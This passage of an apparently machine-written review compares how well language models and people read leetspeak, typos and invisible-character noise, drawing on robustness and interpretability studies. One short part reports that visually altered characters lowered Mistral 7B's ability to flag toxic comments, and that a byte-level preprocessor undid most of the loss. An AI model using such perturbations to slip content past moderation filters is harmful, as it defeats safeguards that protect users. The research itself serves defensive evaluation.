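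- Phonetic attacks respell a word so that it still sounds roughly the same, as in "berthday".
- Typo attacks delete, insert or rearrange characters, or imitate slips of the finger.
- Visual attacks use similar-looking characters. Two of the three methods came from Eger and colleagues.

Five people from the researchers' university saw 160 examples, then each tried to identify 500 words in a spreadsheet. They identified between 62.0 and 68.2 percent of them. They averaged 72.3 percent on phonetic attacks, 63.2 percent on visual attacks and 56.9 percent on typos. Image-based replacements were by far the hardest visual attacks, and people identified only 47 percent of those words.

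This is far below a perfect score, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with the 93 percent in the earlier study. A reader who gets each letter right 93 percent of the time, independently of the others, will get every letter of a seven-letter word right only about 60 percent of the time. The people in the earlier study also had whole sentences to help them, though their text was more heavily damaged.

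The models were current in 2023, and developers have long since replaced them. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were proprietary, while anyone could download Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral. The number after each downloadable model's full name is its size in billions of parameters. The table shows how many percentage points each model scored above or below the human average.

| Model | All classes, no examples | All classes, 50 examples | Visual attacks, no examples |
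|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +5.9 | +8.7 | +11.3 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | −0.1 | +4.8 | −1.0 |
| PaLM 2 | −2.8 | +2.0 | −8.7 |
| Falcon 40B | −11.3 | −1.6 | −20.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | −13.6 | −8.0 | −22.9 |
| Mistral 7B | −15.1 | −9.9 | −30.4 |
| Falcon 7B | −40.7 | −22.7 | −54.0 |

With 50 worked examples, GPT-4 scored 8.7 points higher than people overall and scored lower than them only on phonetic attacks. The open models did far worse on visual attacks than on any other kind. Without examples, the smaller Falcon model recovered about 9 percent of visually altered words, and the best open model recovered about 42 percent. Larger versions of the same model did better, and their advantage came increasingly from short words, which were harder for every model.

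These results show that the open models of 2023 had real trouble with look-alike characters, but they count against the general claim that people can read altered words and language models can't. Moffett and Dhingra couldn't rule out that the companies behind the proprietary models cleaned up unusual characters before the text reached the model, which would have helped most with visual attacks.

The human scores also need some adjustment. People got only 90.2 percent of the 23 unaltered words in the spreadsheets right, perhaps because they mistyped some and "corrected" others. If they lost a tenth of the altered words in the same way, they would have recognised about 71 percent of them, and GPT-4's lead in the mixed test would shrink from 8.7 points to less than 2. The volunteers expected to finish 500 words in about an hour, or roughly seven seconds per word. Nobody timed them, and fatigue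 may have lowered their scores as much as unlimited time raised them.

#### Adding the context back

People rarely see an altered word alone, so Moffett and Dhingra also tested three open models on words in context. They altered one word in each of 5,000 scientific abstracts published after the models were released. With visual attacks, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 recovered 57 percent of the words when shown them alone and about 74 percent when shown the whole abstract. With context, it recovered half of the words it had missed, but it also missed 8 percent of those it had recovered alone. Mistral 7B gained less from context, recovering 36 percent of the words it had missed.

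The researchers conclude that context helps but doesn't remove the underlying weakness. Only the models received the abstracts, so the results don't show how much the same context would help people, which would be useful to know for the leet argument. Some of the missed words may have been too badly damaged or too unpredictable for anyone to identify.

Mistral 7B also became worse at identifying hateful, offensive and toxic social media comments when the researchers visually altered half of the words in them. Its average AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.65. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen harmful comment a higher score than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

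#### A specialist that fails outside its training

Moffett and Dhingra reversed most of that damage with ByT5, a small model that reads bytes instead of tokens. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on examples of the task, then used it to restore suspicious words before passing the comments to Mistral. Mistral's AUC recovered to 0.77.

After training on visual attacks, ByT5 beat people by 15.7 points on new words altered in the same ways, a wider margin than GPT-4's. But a version trained on phonetic and typo attacks scored 40.9 points below people on visual ones. ByT5 also did poorly when the method changed within the visual class. After training only on replacements with the same official description, it recovered 98.0 percent of words altered that way, but only 22.5 percent of words altered by another visual method and 12.4 percent of those with image-based replacements. Larger versions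 barely differed. The researchers suspect that ByT5 memorised which character stands for which.

ByT5 generalised only shallowly, since it succeeded on familiar substitutions but failed on unfamiliar ones of a similar kind. GPT-4, by contrast, beat people on visual attacks by 11.3 points with no examples, by 12.1 points with 50 visual examples and by 10.2 points when all 50 examples came from the other classes. Its developers may have trained it on similar spellings, so the comparison doesn't prove that it had learned a general rule. But it didn't need to see visual substitutions in the prompt to do well, so judging it by ByT5's results would have been wrong.

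### What makes a human baseline fair

Small changes in procedure can shift human scores considerably, as a dispute over a related claim shows. In 2024, Dentella and the four researchers who wrote the leet paper reported that people answered about 90 percent of short comprehension questions correctly and outperformed every model tested. One question was whether Mary was kissed, given that she kissed Cleo and Alice. The expected answer is no, though many people would assume that somebody kissed her back.

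In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the same items to 120 people. Half saw the statements and the question together and answered 85.2 percent correctly. The other half saw the question only after the statements had disappeared and answered 73.0 percent correctly. Two of the older models, GPT-4 and Falcon 180B, had done better than the second group. Two newer models that reason in steps, o1-mini and GPT-5, beat both groups. The original 90 percent also included some very easy control questions, such as whether a red door is red.

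Rakshit and colleagues consider the version without rereading the better test of ordinary comprehension, because people usually hear or read a sentence once. They acknowledge the objection that a model has the entire text available while it answers, so people should too, and they report both results. The objection seems stronger for leetspeak, since someone who sees "7h3 1457 7r41n" on a page can reread it.

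Grading can also distort a comparison. Rakshit and colleagues asked a new group of people to check 840 written answers from the models. By majorities of at least four fifths, these judges accepted 191 answers that the first study had marked wrong and rejected 54 that it had marked right. Graders of the leet task could disagree in similar ways, for instance over whether to accept "9" in place of "nine".

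How much time people and models should get depends on what the comparison is meant to test. To test whether they know the rule that turns digits back into letters, a study should let people look at the sentence for as long as they like and let the model reason before it answers. A test of effortless reading should give people a time limit and have the model answer at once. Giving people unlimited time while requiring an immediate answer from the model would exaggerate the human advantage. Perea and colleagues come closest to measuring effortless reading, but a 50-millisecond prime has no obvious equivalent for a language model.

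## How accuracy falls as more characters are changed

The argument's second premise is that language models decode less of a text as more of its characters are changed. Published accuracy curves do mostly slope downward, but part of the decline comes from arithmetic rather than from worse decoding.

Suppose a program changes each replaceable letter with probability p, independently of the others, and a word has five such letters. The word stays intact with probability (1 − p)⁵, so its chance of being damaged is 67 percent at p = 0.2 and 97 percent at p = 0.5. This matters because a model usually receives a common word as one familiar token only when every letter is in place.

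Accuracy falls even more steeply when it is scored by exact match on whole sentences. If errors are independent, a model that recovers 95 percent of words gets 54 percent of 12-word sentences entirely right, while one that recovers 99 percent gets 89 percent, so a 4-point difference in word accuracy becomes a 35-point difference in sentence accuracy.

The table below combines the two calculations for an imaginary model that correctly reads every intact word and 95 percent of altered words, no matter how much they were changed.

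| Chance that a letter changes | Words left intact | 12-word sentences fully recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 55% |
| 1 | 0% | 54% |

The score drops by a third by the time a fifth of the letters have changed, then levels off. Heavy damage is no harder for this model than light damage. Supporting the premise would take either a curve that keeps falling after nearly every word is altered or a score that measures how much of the damage a model repairs.

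### Restoring the original text

Some researchers ask a model to write out the original text, while others ask a question in altered text and check only the answer. In *Mind Scramble*, Yu, Mao and colleagues (2024) did both with eight models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT families. They reordered, inserted and deleted characters, words and sentences in more than 20 ways.

The two kinds of score can diverge. GPT-4 did 0.2 to 2.2 percent better on yes-or-no questions about a passage when the text was scrambled. This gain is unlikely to reflect better reading, because a model can often answer such questions from a few recognisable words and general knowledge. In a maths problem, a single misread number can make the answer wrong even if the model has decoded everything else. Yu and colleagues also found that models used more tokens and time on scrambled text, much as human readers slow down.

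Tests that ask models to restore altered text measure most directly how well they decode it. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) scrambled all the letters within 20, 50 or 100 percent of the words in a text and asked models to restore it after seeing a few examples. The score was the share of the scrambling that a model undid. If scrambling puts a text 100 edits away from the original and the model's answer is 5 edits away, the score is 95 percent. More scrambling doesn't lower this score by itself.

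| Model | 20% of words | 50% of words | All words | All words, first and last letters kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.5% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.6% | 77.3% | 72.6% | 90.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | 80.1% | 72.1% | 37.4% | 89.0% |
| Falcon 180B | 84.6% | 67.8% | 13.3% | 87.6% |

Falcon repaired 85 percent of the damage when four words in five were intact and 13 percent when none were. The scrambled words were just as badly scrambled in both cases, so the difference must come from the words around them. Falcon was apparently using the intact words to work out the damaged ones, which is close to what the leet paper calls top-down feedback.

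Falcon also did well when every word kept its first and last letters, though this rule leaves words of up to three letters unchanged, so some nearby words were intact as well. GPT-4 scored about the same in every condition, even without either kind of help, so at least one model could handle this form of severe alteration by 2023.

Scrambled words are easier to read than leetspeak in one respect, because they keep all the original letters. A model can solve "tlsa" as an anagram of "last" or "salt" and use the sentence to choose between them, but "1457", leetspeak for "last", contains none of the word's letters. GPT-4's steady accuracy on scrambled text therefore doesn't show how well it would read text with rising amounts of leetspeak.

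### Answering questions in altered text

*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* tests Llama models from 2024, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on altered trivia questions. The researchers made 4 or 16 changes to the questions, using one of 15 kinds of change at a time, including leetspeak, and averaged the results.

| Model size | No changes | 4 changes | 16 changes | Share of the original score kept at 16 |
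|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 33.8% | 19.2% | 7.8% | 23% |
| 3 billion | 54.9% | 38.4% | 18.9% | 34% |
| 8 billion | 69.1% | 51.9% | 28.3% | 41% |
| 70 billion | 72.8% | 70.6% | 50.3% | 69% |

With 4 character changes, the largest model lost hardly any of its score, while the smallest lost more than two fifths. With 16 changes, even the largest lost nearly a third. A fixed number of changes does more harm to short questions, so neither 4 nor 16 changes is equally severe for every question. For example, 16 changes would affect more than half of the 30 characters in "What is the capital of France?"

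The averages also mix leetspeak with changes that leave the original words intact, such as an added emoji or "lol". Results for the largest model at 16 changes had a standard deviation of 14.5 points, so some kinds of change must have lowered scores far more than others. The leetspeak was unusually varied, with 93 substitutions, including # for H and < for K, which many people who can read "l4ngu4g3" would find puzzling. The table therefore shows that larger models handle altered text better, but not how steeply their scores fall on leetspeak alone.

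The study mainly examined quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 lowered accuracy on altered questions only slightly. For a given amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits generally did better than a smaller one at 16. Moderate compression is therefore unlikely to explain why models struggle with altered text, though accuracy fell at 2 bits.

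#### Typing errors in twelve languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. Their program imitates typing slips on the keyboards of 12 languages and sets the number of typos at 10, 40 or 70 percent of the number of words. The mildest version of the train sentence, "Th3 last train l3av3s at nin3", has four changes in six words, which is close to their highest setting.

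Scores fell at every step, but by very different amounts. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the Qwen models lost almost nothing at the 10 percent rate. Their reading comprehension scores dropped from just over 50 to about 45 at the same rate. Their maths scores fell by about a third, from about 40 to about 27, at the 70 percent rate. The researchers put no typos in numbers, whether written as digits or as words, so the maths problems stayed solvable.

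Larger models were more robust here too. Typos lowered the smallest Gemma model's score by 9.9 percent and the largest model's by 3.7 percent. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't make models more robust, and neither did instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but sometimes made the losses from typos larger.

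#### When a typo changes the problem

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell much more steeply. They put one typo in each of 5 to 30 percent of the words, either hitting a neighbouring key or swapping two letters. For comparison, they also inserted fillers such as "um", which lengthen the text without changing its existing words. The table shows average scores for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The maths problems are at school level, and the practical questions ask which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work.

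| Task and change | 0% | 5% of words | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, fillers | 69% | 69% | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Maths, wrong keys | 69% | 62% | 56% | 38% | 19% |
| Maths, swapped letters | 69% | 55% | 44% | 23% | 11% |
| Practical questions, wrong keys | 80% | 71% | 63% | 53% | 49% |

In this test, typos could land on numbers. When a swap at the 10 percent rate hit a numeral, 77 percent of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33 percent when it hit only other words. If "14 eggs" becomes "15 eggs", even a perfect reader will get the wrong answer. If a problem has three essential numbers and a typo in any of them makes the answer wrong, then altering 30 percent of words leaves all three intact only 34 percent of the time. Models that solve 69 percent of intact problems would then solve about 24 percent even if they misread nothing, which is not far above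 the 19 percent that Zhu and colleagues measured for wrong-key typos.

A related experiment confirms that the effect of a typo depends on where it is. The researchers added typos to maths problems that contained an irrelevant sentence, placing them either in that sentence or in the part needed for the solution. Typos in the needed part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while those in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

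Numbers can't explain the drop in accuracy on the practical questions, where the models did no better than guessing. The drop is surprisingly large, since only three words in ten had a changed letter. Rayner and colleagues' students coped with swapped letters in even more of the words. Small models may be that sensitive to changed letters. But Zhao and colleagues, who kept typos out of the instructions, found smaller losses at higher typo rates, so typos in other parts of the prompt, such as the instructions, may have caused some of the drop.

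The kind of change can matter more than the number of changes. Zhu and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 text with the sort of misread characters that scanning produces, the closest of their changes to leetspeak. With a fifth of the words altered, it answered 91 percent of reading questions and 93 percent of maths problems correctly, compared with 88 and 95 percent on clean text. Swapping letters in only a tenth of the words reduced its maths score to 79 percent. Each test had 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but the fall from 95 to 79 percent is too large to dismiss.

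#### What an average leaves out

A model's average accuracy can stay flat even when many of its answers change. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) describes replacing words with others that people commonly confuse with them. This changed about fifty of each model's answers on a set of science questions, but barely altered any model's average score because lucky corrections cancelled out new mistakes. Following individual questions from one severity to the next would show whether a model's answers are unaffected or its corrections and mistakes offset each other.

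### Working with single letters

Reading leetspeak requires a model to notice a single character inside a word, so tests with direct questions about individual letters are also informative. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) gave such tasks to eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, using English words and random strings of the same lengths.

Several models almost always correctly identified whether a word contained a given letter. Larger models counted the characters in a word more accurately. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose from 69.8 percent at 2 billion parameters to 88.0 percent at 9 billion and 95.8 percent at 27 billion. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, correctly calculated the number of edits between two strings 89 percent of the time, but no other model exceeded 43 percent. When asked to copy the characters between two numbered positions in a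 long text, the best model was exactly right only 6.75 percent of the time.

Reasoning in writing before answering did not always help. Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95.2 percent of the time when it answered at once and 88.6 percent when it reasoned first.

Larni and colleagues compared random strings with English 197 times and found a clear difference in 25 comparisons. The random strings were easier in 23 of those, which the researchers attribute to token length. A token covered an average of 3.2 characters of an English word but only 1.9 of a random string. Shorter tokens seem to make single letters easier to find, even though they make words harder to recognise. Decoding "l4ngu4g3" requires both finding letters and recognising the word, so it isn't obvious whether splitting it into six or more tokens does more harm than good.

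In English words, counting accuracy without reasoning fell from 97.7 percent for words of one token to 46.2 percent for words of six or more. Splitting words into more tokens may not explain this drop, because words with more tokens are also longer, and counting is harder in long words. The comparison between strings of equal length is more trustworthy, and it shows the opposite trend.

Splitting words into characters can also have little effect on accuracy in a longer task. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports that Qwen3-30B solved 91.4 percent of school maths problems when it received them one character at a time, compared with 94.1 percent when it received them normally.

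*The Strawberry Problem*, by Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues, used 19 artificial tasks to track models' skill with letters during training and found that it emerged suddenly and late. If the ability to read leetspeak emerges the same way, two otherwise similar models could lose accuracy at very different rates as more characters are changed, because only one has acquired the ability. A steep drop in an older model's accuracy would then be a poor guide to how its successors will perform.

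### The strongest models tested so far

Most of these results come from open models, many of them small. The newest proprietary model with scores in these studies is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Zhu and colleagues tested with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. They altered 10 percent of the words and used 100 questions from each of four tests.

| GPT-5.4 | Clean text | Wrong keys | Swapped letters |
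|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| With reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

GPT-5.4 started from a higher score than the small open models, but typos still lowered its score by 5 to 15 points. Reasoning didn't remove the loss, but there is only weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that it makes the loss worse because early misreadings spread through the later steps. For wrong keys, the scores with and without reasoning differed by 5.7 points. With 400 questions in all, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. The effect also varied between tests. Reasoning lowered the score from 77 to 63 percent when the model had to choose the best continuation of a text, but raised it from 79 to 83 percent on the practical questions.

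*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning. Its typo program gave every word an even chance of being altered but left equations alone. Typos alone lowered Claude's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by only about 2 percent.

The researchers also tried several kinds of changes to the words on six multiple-choice tests, including typos, missing small words and altered spacing, and looked for the most damaging one on each test. The worst change lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude and 9.3 for GPT-5. The open models lost between 7.1 and 9.4 points, so the strongest models had little or no advantage by this measure. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

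When words were changed in the most damaging ways, written reasoning reduced Claude's average loss slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. This runs against the idea that reasoning generally amplifies misreadings. Neither study asked the strongest models to write out the restored text before answering, which would have separated failures of reading from failures of reasoning.

Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typos for only two models, the open models Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The accuracy of both fell fairly steadily as typos increased. Claude, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each have scores at only one setting, so the results show that typos lower their accuracy but not how it changes as typos increase.

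There is therefore good evidence that accuracy falls as more characters are changed when open models answer questions, at least for models released up to 2025. The evidence is weaker for decoding. In 2023, GPT-4's accuracy already stayed about level as more letters were scrambled. On trivia questions, larger models now lose little accuracy when few characters are changed, but they still lose accuracy when many are. None of these studies measures how well GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 or any later model restores leetspeak at several levels of severity, and none tests GPT-6 or any Gemini model on altered text at all.

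Tran, who works at IBM, has built a tool that could help fill this gap. It applies 68 kinds of change to a text, including leetspeak. The changes that don't rely on a language model give the same result every time, so different laboratories can test models on identical sentences. A study of how models handle these changes is under way.

Researchers running such a study would need to decide carefully which altered texts still count as readable. Tran asked Llama 3.3 whether each altered text had kept its meaning, and it gave low scores to character changes as a group, although Tran expects human readers to recover the same meaning. Using Llama 3.3 to filter out unreadable sentences might therefore remove the ones that people can read but models can't.

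## How a model recovers words from broken tokens

A reader who comes across "f14t" can work out the intended word from two kinds of evidence, the spelling and the rest of the sentence. Probability theory gives a rule for combining them:

P(word | string, context) ∝ P(string | word) × P(word | context)

The left side is the probability that the writer meant a particular word, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the chance that someone who meant that word would write it this way. The second is the chance that the word would appear at that point in the sentence. The reader multiplies the two for each candidate word, then divides each product by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1.

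In the compact leet table, 1 can stand for I or L, so "f14t" is either "flat" or "fiat". Suppose writers of leetspeak turn every I into a 1 but only half of their L's. The spelling then favours "fiat" by two to one. These rates are invented, as are the figures for context in this table.

| Sentence | Candidate | Spelling | Context | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They live in a f14t above the bakery. | flat | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
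| | fiat | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.1% |
| The emperor ruled by f14t. | flat | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.05% |
| | fiat | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.95% |

Context easily outweighs the spelling in both sentences. In "She sold her f14t in Turin", the word could be "flat" or "Fiat", the local car manufacturer. If the two were equally likely before considering the spelling, the spelling would give "Fiat" a probability of 67 percent. The string may also be unaltered, since a parts catalogue might list an F14T.

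This formula shows what a language model has to learn, although nobody programs the formula into it and the model may never calculate the two factors separately. A model that hasn't learned that 4 can mean A will fail even when the context is clear, while one that doesn't use context will fail mainly on ambiguous words. The model also has to put the word together from its tokens. GPT-4's tokeniser would split "f14t" into f, 14 and t, so the two digits share a token.

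### Broken words and damaged words

Altered text usually gives a model both unfamiliar tokens and wrong characters. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested these two problems separately in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, an expanded version of *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. They first left the spelling intact and overrode the tokeniser, so that models received school maths problems one character at a time.

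| Model | Normal tokens | One character per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |

The largest models lost only 3 to 5 points, while the smallest lost more than half of its score. Cutting each word at a random point did even less harm, lowering Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 94.1 to 93.5 percent. The models didn't mention the odd tokens or piece the words back together in their written answers, so they must have recovered the words internally.

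This supports the argument's third premise, that the form of the input doesn't by itself explain why models do worse on altered text. For a large model, broken tokens alone explain only a small drop in performance. But the single letters in this test were still the right letters, so the result doesn't show how much models lose because they can't see that a 4 looks like an A.

#### Invisible characters

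The researchers then inserted one, two or three variation selectors after every visible character, including spaces. These are invisible codes that normally select a particular form of a symbol. The text looks normal to a person, but a model has to ignore the added codes to read it. In the table, "thinking" means the model reasons in writing before it answers.

| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
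|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, no thinking | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Llama had handled single letters well, but its score fell to 10 percent when each letter was followed by an invisible character. Models that handle the same kind of broken token can therefore differ greatly in how well they filter out noise. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

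Accuracy also depended on how varied the noise was. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1 percent of problems when the researchers inserted the same invisible character every time, but only 2.2 percent when they drew from all 256 selectors. Adding more noisy text before the problem also hurt. With one selector per character, accuracy fell from 43.4 to 5.2 percent when the researchers put an irrelevant story first. A program that deleted every selector would do equally well at any length, so the model was apparently using a less reliable method.

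The tokeniser did serious harm in one case. When the researchers inserted a visible "A" after each character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2 percent of problems, fewer than when they inserted two A's. The tokeniser had often merged the single A and a neighbouring letter into one token, which hid both letters. When the researchers forced the tokeniser to keep every character separate, more A's did more harm, as one would expect. Leet digits can't merge with letters this way if the tokeniser always splits letters from digits.

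#### Scrambled letters and typing errors

Zhuo and colleagues also scrambled words or gave them four typing errors each. To make the errors, a program deleted one letter, replaced another, swapped two adjacent characters and inserted a random letter, which might turn "world" into "w0adl". The replacements included leet digits and characters from neighbouring keys. Numerals and words of one or two letters stayed intact.

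| Model and change | 0% of words | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner, scrambled | 94.4% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.1% | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner, typing errors | 94.4% | 74.8% | 61.4% | 45.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, scrambled | 94.1% | 71.6% | 60.5% | 51.3% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, typing errors | 94.1% | 48.2% | 29.5% | 12.2% | 1.1% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell by 4 points when every word was scrambled, but by 78 when every word had four typing errors. The inference formula helps explain the difference. A scrambled word can only be one of its anagrams, so "wlrod" must be "world". With typing errors, "w0adl" could come from "world", "wall" or "weald", and once every word is damaged, the context no longer helps much to choose between them.

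Like scrambling, leetspeak removes very little information for a reader who knows the table, even when every letter that can change has changed. For example, "1457" can be read as "last" or "iast" under the compact table, but only "last" is a word. Ambiguity therefore doesn't usually explain why a model fails on heavy leetspeak. The model may never have learned the table, or it may have trouble applying it many times in a row.

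### Rewriting the text before answering

Models sometimes write out a clean copy of garbled text before working on it. Zhuo and colleagues tested whether this helps by having Qwen3-30B sort its own answers to the maths problems in which an invisible character followed each visible one.

| What the answer contained | Share of answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A faithful copy of the problem | 22.4% | 93% |
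| A copy with mistakes | 44.9% | 28% |
| No copy | 32.7% | 33% |

When a model copied the problem accurately, its answer was almost always correct, but it did no better with a faulty copy than with no copy at all. These figures don't prove that copying helps, because a model can more easily copy a problem it has already understood.

Asking for a clean copy did raise the scores. With an instruction to remove the meaningless characters before solving the problem, Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 43.4 to 66.0 percent. One worked example raised it to 78.8 percent. Llama 3.1 70B, which had rarely tried to copy the problem, improved from 10.0 to 16.2 percent with the instruction and to 50.8 percent with the example. But both kinds of prompt also showed the model what was wrong with the text, which might have helped even without a written copy. With three invisible characters, Qwen3-30B reached only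 8.5 percent even when given the example.

Researchers came closer to isolating the effect of copying by giving Qwen3-30B scrambled and mistyped problems and either requiring or forbidding it to rewrite them.

| Change | Required to rewrite | Forbidden to rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of words scrambled | 76.0% | 68.8% |
| 50% scrambled | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| 70% scrambled | 51.8% | 43.1% |
| All scrambled | 34.5% | 35.0% |
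| 30% with typing errors | 48.7% | 47.6% |
| 50% with typing errors | 25.3% | 28.1% |
| 70% with typing errors | 9.1% | 14.5% |

Rewriting added 7 to 9 points when some of the words were scrambled, but it didn't help when all of them were. It helped little with typing errors and sometimes hurt. So most of the denoising must happen before the model writes anything. The model's copies of the input also suggest this. When the input contained t, h and e with invisible characters between them, the model wrote "the" as a single token, even after seeing an example that spelled words out letter by letter. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the model recovers words internally and that writing mainly helps it put together the meaning of the whole problem.

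Longer reasoning also has mixed effects. When every word was scrambled, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 90.4 percent and its ordinary chat model scored 82.6 percent, but thinking lowered Qwen3-235B's score from 71.6 to 58.0 percent.

### Inside the network

A language model is a stack of layers. It keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, at each token's position, and every layer updates this list in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. So when the tokeniser splits a word, the last piece is the first position with access to the whole word.

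*From Tokens to Words* (2024) described detokenisation, the process of turning tokens back into words, as central to how language models work. It also proposed that a model has an "inner lexicon", a store of words that is separate from the tokeniser's vocabulary and may be spread over several layers.

#### How early layers assemble a word

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this process in Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. They took common words that have their own token and fed them to the model in two pieces. Near the end of the network, they measured the similarity between the hidden state at the last piece and the one that the intact word produces. A similarity of 1 means the two states point in the same direction.

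| Word | Pieces | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| folder | fo + lder | 0.94 |
| food | fo + od | 0.51 |
| poor | po + or | 0.91 |
| error | err + or | 0.48 |

Whether the model recovers a word can depend heavily on where the word is split. The model recovered "advanced" when it received "ad" and "vanced". When it received "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" or "iet" next, as if the "d" had started "draft" or "diet".

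Busigin and Pinter looked for where the model assembles a word from its pieces by copying parts of the computation from a word it recovered into one it didn't. Most of the assembly happened in the second layer. Attention there carries a weak signal about the first piece to the position of the last, and the feed-forward network combines the two into something close to the whole word. For pairs that differ in the first piece, such as "po + or" and "err + or", copying the attention output closed 53 percent of the gap between failure and success. For pairs that differ in the second piece, such as "fo + lder" and "fo + od", copying the attention output closed 1 percent of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53 percent.

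The researchers found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested. In models with the now common way of encoding token positions, the steps were spread over one to five layers. The steps also worked for words split into as many as six pieces, with the middle pieces passing information along. "l4ngu4g3" splits into at least six pieces, but the experiment used only words with their normal letters.

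#### Whether the model uses the recovered word

A model could recover a word without ever using it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* by giving three models questions one character at a time. At each layer, they found the five vocabulary tokens that best matched the hidden state at each position. They counted a word from the question as recovered if it appeared among the five at any position. The table shows the results for a set of easy science questions.

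| Model | Words recovered at the best layer | Change in accuracy from normal text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8% | −2.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.9% | −35.8 points |

Qwen lost the least accuracy even though the method found only about half of its words, so either the method misses some recovered words or Qwen can stay accurate without recovering every word. Timing also seems to matter, since Llama recovered only about a quarter of the words in its early layers and most of the others too late to help.

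Yang and colleagues then removed the part of the hidden state that pointed towards each recovered word. Accuracy dropped sharply when they began removing it in the early layers but hardly changed when they began in the late layers. Preventing the letters of a word from exchanging information in the early layers also reduced recovery and accuracy. The models were apparently using the recovered words to understand the question.

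These findings show that models can rebuild a word's representation from pieces that have little to do with its meaning. This contradicts the strict form of the hypothesis behind the leet task, which was that models rely on fixed associations between words and vectors. A model limited to such associations could not get from the eight separate letters of "language" to what it knows about the word. The hypothesis could still hold for leetspeak, since neither study changed any letters. To read "l4ngu4g3", a model must treat the 4s as letters even though it has learned to treat them as numbers. But Moffett and Dhingra's results suggest that some models could do this by 2023, because GPT-4 beat people at identifying visually altered words without any context.

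#### Neurons that respond to typos

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) identified neurons that respond to typos. They gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word being defined, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They then inserted random letters or digits into the definitions, as in "a youneg s5wan". To separate the effect of the typos from that of the broken tokens, they also tested correctly spelled definitions split into the same number of tokens. They called the 0.5 percent of neurons that responded most specifically to the typos "typo neurons".

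| Gemma 2 model | One typo | One typo, typo neurons off | No typo | No typo, typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 86% | 73% | 100% | 84% |
| 9 billion | 93% | 90% | 100% | 93% |
| 27 billion | 95% | 91% | 100% | 96% |

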